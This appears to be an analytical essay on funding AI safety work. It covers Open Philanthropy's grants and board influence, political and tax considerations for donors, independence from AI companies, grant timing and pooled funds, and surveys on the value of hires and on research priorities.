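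Open Philanthropy's test was whether the partnership made "concrete differences" to what OpenAI did. There is little public evidence that it did. Moskovitz points to Karnofsky's efforts to get other leaders to spend time on safety, but admits that a single director's influence is hard to establish. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei launched Anthropic as a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board later that year.

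Toner was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she lost her seat after staff brought him back by threatening to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor. A law firm hired by the new board found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety. The crisis is therefore weak evidence on whether safety-minded directors can stop a dangerous project, but it is a good test of how much power a board seat gives when staff and investors disagree with the board.

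Open Philanthropy had even less influence over the company's restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business. It dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Under the final arrangement in October 2025, the nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general could negotiate these terms because OpenAI had begun as a charity. The early donors therefore helped to create a legal restraint that outlasted Karnofsky's board seat, although OpenAI was already a charity before Open Philanthropy gave it any money.

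### When a grant might backfire

A donor who ignores the chance of harm can badly overestimate a grant's value. For example, a hypothetical grant might have a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 3 basis points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 4. The expected benefit is 1.8 basis points and the expected harm is 1.6, so the grant lowers expected risk by only 0.2 basis points. A donor who counted only the benefit would overestimate the grant's value ninefold, and a small error in the probabilities could mean that the grant actually raises expected risk.

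These probabilities are hard to estimate. As Campos and Schiff explain, funders have to rely on theories about which developments are dangerous, and people with opposite theories can disagree about whether the same grant helped. Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports people working on AI risk, closed one of its main programmes because its leaders feared it might have helped accelerate AI.

Donors can take some precautions without giving up much. A donor can pay for a specific piece of safety work instead of giving general support to a company that builds AI. This only partly works, because the company may then move its own safety budget to other projects. A donor can also fund an independent group that tests the company's models, as Coefficient did with Redwood Research, so that the company gets no extra money to train larger ones. Refusing to support anyone close to the industry would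 avoid more harm, but the donor would lose the chance to learn what the companies are doing.

### Paying for experts in government

In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm. CSET's analysts wrote about AI, computer chips and China for officials who needed technical advice, much as Carter's team had written about Soviet weapons.

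In 2021 Matheny took a senior technology post in the Biden White House, and two others from CSET, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, joined the National Security Council. In October 2022 the government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. While at CSET, Khan had argued for such controls, so the grant plausibly influenced their design.

The government would probably have imposed some controls anyway. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and both parties wanted a tougher China policy. Matheny could also have joined the White House without CSET, given his previous job. The strongest case for CSET, as for Carnegie and MacArthur, is that it had worked out the technical details before officials needed them.

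People disagree about whether the chip controls reduced the risk from AI. The controls may give American developers a longer lead and therefore more room to slow down, as Amodei believes. They may also push China to build its own chip industry and make a joint agreement on AI harder to reach. CSET could therefore have had a large influence on policy and still have increased the risk.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has used a more direct method since 2022, paying technical experts to work for a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The experiments in two state legislatures suggest that legislators trust information from their own staff more than the same information from lobbyists. If so, this may be an efficient way to influence policy.

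It also invites suspicion. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's fellows were working in offices that were helping write AI policy. Critics complained that a billionaire was buying influence over Congress. They feared that the fellows would direct attention to speculative catastrophes instead of existing harms such as biased software, and to licensing rules that would protect leading companies with ties to the funder.

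Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, that the host offices choose and supervise the fellows, and that its donors have no say in placements. This answers the charge that anyone gives the fellows orders, but not the broader worry, because a fellow who already shares a funder's priorities doesn't need orders to act on them. On the other hand, legislators already rely on company lobbyists for technical advice, and few offices could afford an AI expert of their own. Horizon could help settle the question by randomly assigning fellows among the offices that want them and comparing the bills and hearings that follow.

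### An elite-led field

Campos and Schiff see such cases as part of a pattern. A small group of wealthy donors, philosophers and programmers built the field, mostly from the overlapping communities of transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Other critics have called it a "near-monoculture". Its members treated AI risk first as a technical puzzle for researchers, which left the public with little to do. The field also became dependent on a few donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried.

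The field's close friendships with people at AI companies are another weakness. Campos and Schiff repeat a comparison with environmental activists who socialise with oil executives, and suggest that such ties may discourage groups from funding anything too hostile to the industry. The field has also often quarrelled with researchers who study bias and surveillance, although both groups want independent audits and more control over companies. People in a narrow circle may also make the same mistakes as each other.

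Campos and Schiff cite Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with few resources, as a different model. He ran advertisements and protests against companies such as Revlon while negotiating with their employees, so the companies could end the bad publicity by agreeing to specific changes. A large popular movement can also make moderate reformers look more reasonable by comparison, though research on this "radical flank effect" finds that it sometimes makes them look less reasonable.

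Defenders of the elite approach can point to 2023, when the Center for AI Safety persuaded the heads of the leading AI companies to sign a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. Campos and Schiff accept that these unusual alliances had a major effect on public debate. A group that had spent the previous decade protesting against the companies would have had much more trouble getting those signatures.

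Nunn–Lugar was an elite project too, and it succeeded even though polls showed most Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union. But no powerful industry stood to lose when the United States secured Soviet warheads, and American contractors earned money from the work. Safety rules for AI would impose costs on some of the richest companies in the world. A breakfast briefing might still persuade 16 senators, but they would soon hear from the companies' lobbyists, and some would want to know whether any voters cared.

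## What individual donors can fund that large funders do not

When a field depends on a few wealthy donors, a person with $5,000 to give may doubt that their gift adds anything, because a large funder might then give the same group $5,000 less, which is called funging. In 2021, the standard reply from advisers in the effective altruism movement was that even if this happens, the gift does about as much good per dollar as the large funder's own marginal grants.

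The reply works only if the large funder soon finds a good use for the freed money. Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, and a gift that replaces its money doesn't free any. The freed dollars may sit unspent until new wealth from AI companies has made them less valuable. Individuals therefore do best to fund work that no large funder would have paid for. Donors, grantmakers and fundraisers have suggested several kinds of such work. Most of them have a stake in being believed, because they raise money, advise donors or recommend grants, but few others know the field well enough to judge.

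### Political gifts and the tax comparison

Private foundations may support a 501(c)(4) group's charitable work, but the law requires extra checks and reporting, and most prefer to fund charities. Foundations cannot give to candidates. Large funders also worry about their reputations when a group attacks particular companies. Individuals have more freedom, and advocates of political giving argue that political work on AI safety is severely short of money. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, which these advocates describe as the most by any 501(c)(4) on the safety side. Washington lobbyists took in about 420 times that amount for AI-related work that year, though not all of it came from opponents of safety rules.

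To exploit this gap, a donor may have to give up a tax deduction. Take someone in the top tax bracket with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity. Since 2026, the federal deduction has saved such a person at most 35 cents per dollar, and gifts up to the first 0.5 per cent of income, here $25,000, earn no deduction. The charity receives $1 million, and the donor's own cost is

$1,000,000 − 0.35 × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

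For the same cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). Each dollar given to the 501(c)(4) must therefore do 1.52 times as much good to match the gift to the charity. If a state deduction saves the donor another 10 per cent of the gift, the multiple rises to about 1.8. But an engineer who earns $3 million and gives only $15,000 in total gets no federal deduction, because the whole gift falls under the 0.5 per cent floor, and so loses nothing in federal tax by choosing the 501(c)(4). Gifts of shares need a separate calculation because of capital gains tax, and AI company employees hold much of their wealth in shares.

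Nobody has measured whether political gifts meet this standard. Zach Stein-Perlman's unexplained figure of five times compares gifts to politicians and PACs with gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. It does not compare those groups with charities.

A donor may also be able to fund advocacy and still get the tax deduction. MIRI, Palisade Research and PauseAI US are charities that try to change public opinion or policy. Many large funders avoid this kind of work whatever the recipient's tax status, so whether a group does research or advocacy may be a better guide to how neglected its work is than whether it is a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4).

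Political money is also less scarce than it was. Anthropic gave Public First Action a total of $40 million in 2026. Coefficient gave $3 million in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress, and has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. ControlAI, which has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more in 2026. A small gift to a 501(c)(4) is now easiest to justify if the group wants rules Anthropic opposes, or would lose credibility by taking the company's money.

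The number of donors to a candidate matters more than their wealth, because each person can give a candidate at most $7,000 over an election cycle. A hundred people who give the maximum supply $700,000, which no billionaire can legally give alone. Supporters of Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, made this argument when he ran for Congress. A rich donor can still fund a super PAC to promote the candidate.

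Even a gift that nobody else could replace may achieve little. The experiments on persuading voters found an average effect of zero in general elections, so the case for giving is better in primaries, although there is less evidence about them. Foreign citizens can give only if they are permanent residents of the United States. A donor's name can also hurt the recipient. Carrick Flynn lost a congressional primary in Oregon in 2022, and some people in the movement think Sam Bankman-Fried's support damaged his chances.

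### Independence from AI companies and from large funders

METR evaluates models made by companies whose employees may soon be among the field's largest donors. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, having a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. METR seems to have tightened its rule, since its head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

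METR cannot take money from Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff. If most new money comes from them, a gift from a teacher or a dentist becomes more useful to METR than to a group without such a rule. Barnes, who was asking for donations at the time, also wrote that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers and that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. METR's list of supporters makes the shortage look less serious, because it shows that independent donors don't have to be small. The list includes Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the Astralis Foundation, which itself takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

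METR's independence also has limits, most of which it discloses. AI companies give it large amounts of free access to their models, which it would otherwise have to buy or do without. Its funding rule covers the companies' employees but not their investors, and it has accepted grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

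Other groups set different limits on industry funding. Epoch AI's *Support us* explains that Epoch gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also takes money from large AI companies such as Google. Epoch has also worked with OpenAI on a mathematics benchmark. Donors who want to fund independent scrutiny should therefore read each group's funding policy before giving.

Large funders have conflicts of interest of their own. Tuna and Moskovitz bought a stake in Anthropic in 2021, worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they moved it into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They can no longer profit from it personally, but any large return will go to their philanthropy, so a law that cut Anthropic's share price could leave them with less to give away.

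Coefficient has gone further with new investments. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, would donate all the shares they get from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the shares could be worth much less. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a commitment of future equity, so the couple's older Anthropic stake probably falls outside it.

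The Next Web points out that the next large source of money for examining AI companies is shares in the two companies under examination, a wider problem that the arrangement cannot protect the field from. If those shares crash, the examiners may lose their funding, and an examiner whose findings cause the crash would hurt its own donors. Money earned in an unrelated industry doesn't have this problem.

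Groups may also need independence from Coefficient. Holden Karnofsky, while he led Open Philanthropy, said that it sometimes supplied 95 per cent of a group's budget. He disliked this because such a group worries about upsetting its funder. At other times, Open Philanthropy aimed to pay a fair share, often about two thirds. Karnofsky thought that each outside dollar drew in less than one extra dollar from Open Philanthropy. It would have drawn in two if Open Philanthropy had always stuck to two thirds, but a funder that likes a group enough will usually fill the gap itself.

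Many think tanks outside the United States avoid depending on an American funder because they don't want to look like its representatives. Money from a British or German donor can help them in a way that the same amount from Coefficient cannot.

### What large funders turn down

By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation. A grant recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund guessed that groups in these areas had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as other groups to get funded. If so, a dollar given to the best unfunded group did 1.5 to 3 times as much good as a marginal dollar from Good Ventures.

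Moskovitz has since reduced this gap through other organisations. With his money, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 recommended grants totalling more than twice the top of its forecast range. He also offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which outside evaluators recommend grants. A donor who relies on the 2025 estimate may find that Moskovitz is already funding the work.

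A large funder's endorsement doesn't guarantee its money either. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, had endorsements from both Coefficient and Longview when it asked other donors for support in *Forethought has room for more funding*. A reader asked why Coefficient would recommend the group to others but not fill its funding gap through Good Ventures. Donors should ask the same about any endorsed group, because the funder may face a legal limit, want the group to have several funders, or have doubts about its next project.

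Some donors disagree with the large funders. A donor who believes that only an international halt to AI development would be safe will see little value in most of Coefficient's grants. If they give to a group that Coefficient would otherwise have funded, they free Coefficient's money for work they think is nearly useless. They would do better to avoid groups that Coefficient might support and fund campaigns for a halt, which most large funders won't fund.

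A project may lack funding because it is bad. Suppose that one in ten of the proposals that large funders reject is excellent and the rest are poor, and that a donor judges 70 per cent of each kind correctly. Out of 100 rejected proposals, the donor will like 7 of the 10 excellent ones and 27 of the 90 poor ones. Only about a fifth of the donor's choices will be excellent, even though the donor's judgement is fairly good. The risk of choosing a bad project is less of a concern when the large funder and the donor disagree about goals. If Coefficient rejects a campaign because it does not want a halt, its decision is little evidence of how well the group would run the campaign.

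Many independent donors can also fund harmful projects that a single cautious funder would reject. If ten donors consider a harmful project and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will fund it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund faced a similar problem and in 2026 asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, though the panel cannot veto a grant. An individual donor can ask a few people who dislike a project why they dislike it.

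### Small and urgent grants

Large funders have reason to pass over small opportunities because each staff member has so much money to direct. The thirteen funders on Manifund's list expect to give about $13 million per staff member in 2026, or roughly $52,000 per working day. A grantmaker who spends two days checking a request for $10,000 could have used that time to direct ten times as much. An individual donor who already knows the applicant may be able to decide in an hour. People who work in the field have the most to offer as small donors because they hear about a colleague's unpaid project or sudden loss of salary before any foundation does.

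There is real demand for small grants. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a project with $1 million from a single donor, received 581 applications and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. Its reviewers endorsed only 91 applications, so most of those it rejected were probably not good value, but 91 was still nearly three times as many as it could fund.

Other funders have recently become much faster. Manifund lists how long applicants can expect to wait.

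| Funder or programme | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund, run through Manifund | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | About a week |
| BlueDot Impact, career grants | Up to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First response within 21 days |
| BlueDot Impact, seed grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks |
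| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Not published | About 2 months after the deadline |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls | Varies | Within 3 months |

BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200, and applying for a rapid grant takes about 15 minutes. Much of its money comes from Coefficient, which gave it $25.6 million over three years. Coefficient's grantmakers therefore don't need to review small requests themselves, and an individual who funds one may be replacing money that Coefficient would have provided through BlueDot.

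Coefficient Giving has also sped up its larger grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician setting up an institute to bring other mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation. It cites this grant as an example of its faster decisions. Most applicants should not expect an answer in 12 days, but it is no longer safe to assume that large funders take six months.

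Individual donors are left with opportunities that only they know about, and with helping people reach the point where a larger funder takes an interest. Coefficient's programme for new organisations starts at $200,000. A founder might be able to apply only because a friend lent them $10,000 for two months of living costs, though BlueDot might have paid if the founder had asked.

### Giving now or later

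In 2018 a donor surveying AI safety concluded that grantmakers had more money than existing groups could use. By 2021, when Bankman-Fried still had his fortune, some people wondered whether small gifts did any good, and advisers increasingly encouraged donors to consider working in the field instead. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls struggling to find worthy applications when he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021.

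FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the surplus turned into a shortage. When Mowshowitz advised the fund again in 2024, he found many good applications, and by 2025 many of the groups were outgrowing what the fund could support. Another adviser to the 2024 round wrote a post urging people to give while money was scarce. One reader replied that it had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares so they could donate sooner.

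In 2026 the usual argument for giving soon is that a dollar is worth more before the expected wealth from AI companies arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a team at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, made this case in December 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Kaufman and Transformer both have an interest in the subject, since SecureBio could benefit from earlier gifts and Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

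Coefficient's spending is better evidence than anyone's advice, because it would lose by giving money away too soon. Coefficient and Good Ventures are giving faster in global health, where Coefficient has less reason to fear the arrival of powerful AI. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that they are doing so because they expect far more philanthropic money in the coming years. They want to meet needs now and create projects that later donors can expand. They are also preparing to advise those donors, so they benefit if the donors have more to fund.

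Giving early is a bet that the new money will come. Suppose that the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the field's yearly funding, as it is under logarithmic returns. If there is a 90 per cent chance that funding will double next year and a 10 per cent chance that it will halve, a dollar held back for a year has an expected value of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65

times that of a dollar given now. If the chance of a fall is 30 per cent, the figure is 0.95, and a good investment return could make waiting the better choice. Some advisers suggested in 2021 that small donors might save money in case a large funder disappeared. Anyone who did so would have found much better uses for it in 2024. Since then, Anthropic's stock market listing has made a large rise in funding more likely, but its shares can fall too.

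Political gifts lose value faster than other gifts when donors delay, because a campaign cannot use a gift that arrives after the election. Delay also hurts new advocacy groups, which may need years to earn the trust of officials and journalists.

Specialists are short of time too, which weakens the argument that individuals in a hurry will choose badly and should leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz spent far more than the required hours on his recommendations and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. He advises people to do their own research if their gift is large relative to their means, and to do only as much as the gift justifies if it is small.

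Some people who work in AI safety communications and policy want donors to avoid shared funds altogether. They argue that these funds blend everyone's views, so donors end up supporting what Coefficient would have chosen anyway. These critics often work on public campaigns, which cautious funds tend to reject, so they would benefit if donors took their advice. Giving to a fund with an unusual strategy would answer their objection. A donor can do that immediately, but the fund may not spend the money promptly.

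### Choosing how to give

Pooled funds let small donors support work that few of them could sensibly study themselves. In 2025, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, or about $690 each, and made six grants. The subjects it supported included talks on arms control between the United States and China. But Longview is now closing the fund, and its private funds are for people giving more than $100,000.

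The Long-Term Future Fund, a common recommendation for small donors in 2021, closed in August 2026. It had given $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but recorded only $1.2 million of grants in 2025. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work, which are among the grants small funds are meant to handle better than large ones. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts donations from the public but had not published any grants by November.

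A fund can also run into trouble even when it has plenty of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers admitted that their 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund never went ahead. Lightcone Commons aims to be quicker and plans monthly rounds, but it charges 5 per cent on top of grants and asks that donors have some real chance of giving at least $50,000 in the next round.

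In regranting, a donor gives a budget to one person whose judgement they trust, so no committee has to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with about 40 people, who each have $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants. Manifund lets members of the public add to its regrantors' budgets or pay for projects directly. It publishes every grant, which makes a regrantor's record easy to check but rules out confidential grants. Manifund handled about $7 million in the first ten months of 2026. It also compiles the list that most of these comparisons come from, and it competes with several of the funds listed.

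A direct gift has no fees and can go to recipients that most funds avoid, but the donor has to do all the checking. A donor lottery can solve that problem for someone with $5,000. If 100 people each put in $5,000, one of them, chosen at random, decides where the whole $500,000 goes. Each has a 1 per cent chance of directing $500,000, so on average they still direct $5,000. But if a proper investigation takes 100 hours, only the winner needs to do it, which saves 9,900 hours. The winner can also talk to groups that would not have time for a $5,000 donor, and can meet the minimums that Longview and ControlAI set.

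A lottery gives one person the whole decision, and that person may have poor judgement or unusual views. Donors also cannot use a lottery for gifts to candidates, because federal law forbids making a contribution in someone else's name, so each donor has to give separately.

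## Surveys and interviews on money, talent and influence

Someone with $5,000 to give may also be able to take a job in AI safety, and the job could do far more than the gift. Several surveys have asked leaders in the field how they would trade off donations against hires. They know their organisations well, but they are guessing about events that never happened, and small changes in the question have produced very different answers.

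### What a hire is worth in donations

For its *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, approached 55 leaders in the effective altruism movement. Of these, 37 replied, including staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, though others worked on animal welfare or global poverty. In one question, the charity asked them how much money would make up for the loss if a typical recent hire had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years.

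Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at a 2024 meeting of leaders who mostly work on building the movement. It asked what would make up for leaving a post empty, and what would make up for hiring the second-best applicant instead of the best.

| Year and loss | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, recent hire stops work for three years (median) | $450,000 | $3 million |
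| 2018, the same (average) | $1.05 million | $7.4 million |
| 2024, post stays empty (average) | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
| 2024, second choice takes the post (average) | $88,737 | $455,278 |

An engineer who is offered a junior research post could instead stay in a better-paid job and give the same organisation $60,000 a year. The 2018 median value for a junior hire works out at $150,000 a year, and on that figure the engineer's work is worth two and a half times the gift.

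But if the engineer turns down the offer, the organisation will hire the runner-up. On the 2024 average, the engineer is worth only $88,737 more than the runner-up, or about $30,000 a year over a three-year stay. The gift is now worth twice as much as the work, so the comparison favours giving. The 2024 answers imply that the second choice would add about two thirds as much to the organisation as the first choice. But they don't count any good the runner-up would do elsewhere if the engineer took the job, which is a reason to accept.

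Ignoring the runner-up is only one reason the 2018 figures were high. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours suggested several others. Most respondents had probably thought for only a couple of minutes, and it is easier to picture losing a colleague than everything the money could buy. They were also valuing people they had already found, trained and learned to trust, whereas doing the same with a new applicant takes senior staff time.

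Some organisations could also raise money whenever they wanted. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much each problem held them back, respondents rated a shortage of talent 2.8 and a shortage of funding 1.5. An organisation with nothing useful to do with another $1 million will ask for a huge sum to give up almost anyone. Its answer then depends more on how little it needs money than on how good the employee is, and a donor can give to a poorer organisation instead.

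Some hires are worth far more than others because managing anyone takes time. In an example from 80,000 Hours, each hire uses $100,000 of a manager's time a year. Someone who produces $150,000 of value adds $50,000 after that cost, while someone who produces $110,000 adds only $10,000. The better hire produces 36 per cent more but is worth five times as much. This supports paying an exceptional person very highly, though few applicants can know beforehand that they are one. 80,000 Hours now advises people not to base career decisions on the survey's figures.

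Respondents to the 2018 survey also estimated what Open Philanthropy should pay to bring in one more person capable of getting a given AI job. The median was $2.5 million both for a technical safety researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI and for a senior security official working on AI in the US government. The average was $3.3 million for the researcher and $11.8 million for the official, because a few people valued the official very highly. Only 18 people answered, so two or three of them could account for most of that difference.

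### Money or people in 2026

More recent interviews suggest that the field has plenty of applicants but too few people able to supervise them. At the end of 2025, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described organisations that had the money to grow but hired only people who needed little help, because they had too few senior researchers to mentor new staff. MATS presents this as a summary of impressions, without counts. It was also seeking donations for its training programme, so it had an interest in finding that the field needs better-prepared people.

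*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 further interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, which would take 56 hours to read at five minutes each. Another hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates a round who looked ready to advance, yet posts in the field stayed empty for months.

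Poor hiring practices may explain some of these vacancies. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described questions that tested candidates' knowledge of the AI safety community more than their ability to do the work. But most of the professionals in the sample had responded to an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. Employers also had reason to be cautious, since some candidates with impressive CVs did badly in trials.

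The engineer has 20 plausible rivals, so the runner-up is probably nearly as good. But if a senior researcher can supervise four juniors, each new senior researcher makes four more junior posts possible as well as doing their own research. A donor can't easily get this effect by paying for higher salaries, because someone who moves from one safety group to another leaves the first group short of a supervisor.

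The people MATS interviewed expect AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Experienced engineers can already spot when an AI system has designed code badly, while beginners often accept it. The shift would make judgement scarcer and routine skill less valuable. However, MATS has not formally checked the predictions in its previous report, from 2024.

Policy experience has been in demand for longer. When leaders were asked in 2018 what the movement would need, government and policy experts got 23 votes, more than any other group, but only seven leaders said their own organisations needed them. Respondents in 2024 again rated this expertise highly, and in the MATS interviews, direct experience of government was the main thing that candidates for governance jobs lacked. Job seekers have reason to be cautious about the 2018 result, because leaders may agree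 that the field needs a skill without planning to hire anyone who has it.

Coefficient Giving's staff say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that grantmakers are scarce too, though the post is also a job advertisement. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model by one forum user, projects that donors would want to give $6.84 billion to AI safety in 2028, but that the field would have too few people to responsibly use more than $0.92 billion. The field would not catch up until 2033.

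The model starts from $220 million of funding in 2025, well under half of Manifund's $566 million. If Manifund's figure grew at the same rate, the field could spend about $2.4 billion in 2028, far less than the $6.84 billion the model assumes donors will give. But nearly all of that $6.84 billion comes from assumptions about Anthropic's founders, whose pledges are revocable, and the OpenAI Foundation, which has paid out very little. If they gave a third of what the model assumes, the shortage of people would hardly matter.

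*We Need Unhobbled Donors* argues that the new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, so a lack of capital will keep limiting some projects. The 2024 survey gives this some support. Although the organisations at the meeting valued good hires highly, they said they could use another $86 million over the next year before extra spending became half as cost-effective as it was at the time.

Overall, the evidence suggests that research groups already supported by large funders need senior people more than money. A lack of money is probably the bigger constraint on work those funders avoid, such as some kinds of political advocacy.

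### What brought people into the field

If experienced people are scarce, funders need to know how the current ones came to work on AI risk. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people about what had most increased the good they expected to do. Most of them were working on or interested in long-term risks, including risks from AI. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports how credit was divided among the influences when people named their few largest.

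| Kind of influence | Approximate share of credit |
|---|---|
| Organisations | 40% |
| Conversations and other contact with particular people | 30% |
| Books, articles and other content | 15% |
| Local groups and discussion platforms | 10% |

Several measures ranked 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute near the top, along with local and university groups. The writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer did as well as whole organisations. Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts would matter more than 100 times as much as the rest, but the answers were much more even.

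The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40 and 55 per cent of all the credit that went to groups. This doesn't show that funders should pay for more groups at elite universities, because students there have unusual opportunities with or without a group, and Open Philanthropy invited mostly people whom its staff or advisers already knew. Open Philanthropy expected to have missed many people doing valuable work, and people who entered the field by routes its advisers didn't know about were less likely to be counted.

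Such results can depend heavily on who is surveyed. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61 per cent named the organisation as the greatest influence on their careers. When it asked the leaders it surveyed in 2018 how they first encountered the ideas of effective altruism, only two mentioned 80,000 Hours, while eight mentioned Singer. The questions were different, but a survey of an organisation's users favours that organisation.

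Most people in the 2020 survey were also success stories. On average they had first heard of these ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age, but the survey left out people who heard at 16 and lost interest, who might have disagreed. Rose thinks most of the influences date from 2015 to 2018, years before ChatGPT. Several interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* said that public discussion of AI risk now reaches professionals far outside the old community, and that job losses in government and technology have freed some of them to move into the field.

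An influence that someone remembers accurately may still have made no difference to their career. Suppose a student reads Singer, joins a university group and then gets careers advice that leads to a job in AI safety. She might give each a third of the credit, but if she would have sought the advice without the group, closing the group would not have changed her career. A funder deciding whether to pay for the group needs to know how many students like her would have entered the field without it.

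A training programme could measure its effect on people's careers by choosing at random among applicants it rates about equally, then comparing the careers of those it accepted and those it turned down some years later. Without such a comparison, estimates of the cost per person recruited depend on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done.

### Expert opinion on industry influence

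Interviews can reveal forms of company influence that don't appear in lobbying reports. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on regulatory capture, in which an industry influences the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. Each expert accounts for about six percentage points, so small differences in how many mention a channel of influence mean little.

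A channel of influence that every expert mentions may not be the most powerful. Lobbying is easy to notice, but Kang found that it barely changed an energy policy's chance of becoming law. Experts can more easily overlook a company's gift to a nonprofit that later comments on the same rule as the company. Interviews are better for discovering possible channels than for judging their power, and researchers can then look for those channels in spending records or drafts of bills.

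### Research priorities and where the money goes

Experts also disagree about which research deserves funding. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and judged information, finance and national security among the most vulnerable sectors. These assessments are of little help in deciding what to fund, because there may be no promising research on a severe risk.

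In *Expert Survey* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of technical research and multiplied their ratings for importance and tractability to get a score for "promise". The definitions of these ratings concerned how far $10 million of funding could reduce severe harms. For example, on an invented scale of 1 to 5, a problem rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability would score 10, while a less important one rated 3 and 4 would score 12.

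The most promising areas in the *Expert Survey* included research on how abilities emerge as models grow, better oversight of AI agents, and tests for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or deceiving people. Work that could not produce usable results within two years was at a disadvantage. According to IAPS, each specialist rated only some of the areas. If each had rated 20, about ten people would have judged each area, too few to distinguish between areas with similar scores.

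Coefficient's largest known grants of 2026 only partly match these priorities. Its grants to Epoch AI and Redwood fit them well, but it gave Resolution more than those two combined for alignment research. The specialists might not object, since they were asked how to spend $10 million for quick results, and a new research organisation may take years to produce anything. Their ranking also predates the large rise in funding, so the best uses for another $10 million may have changed.

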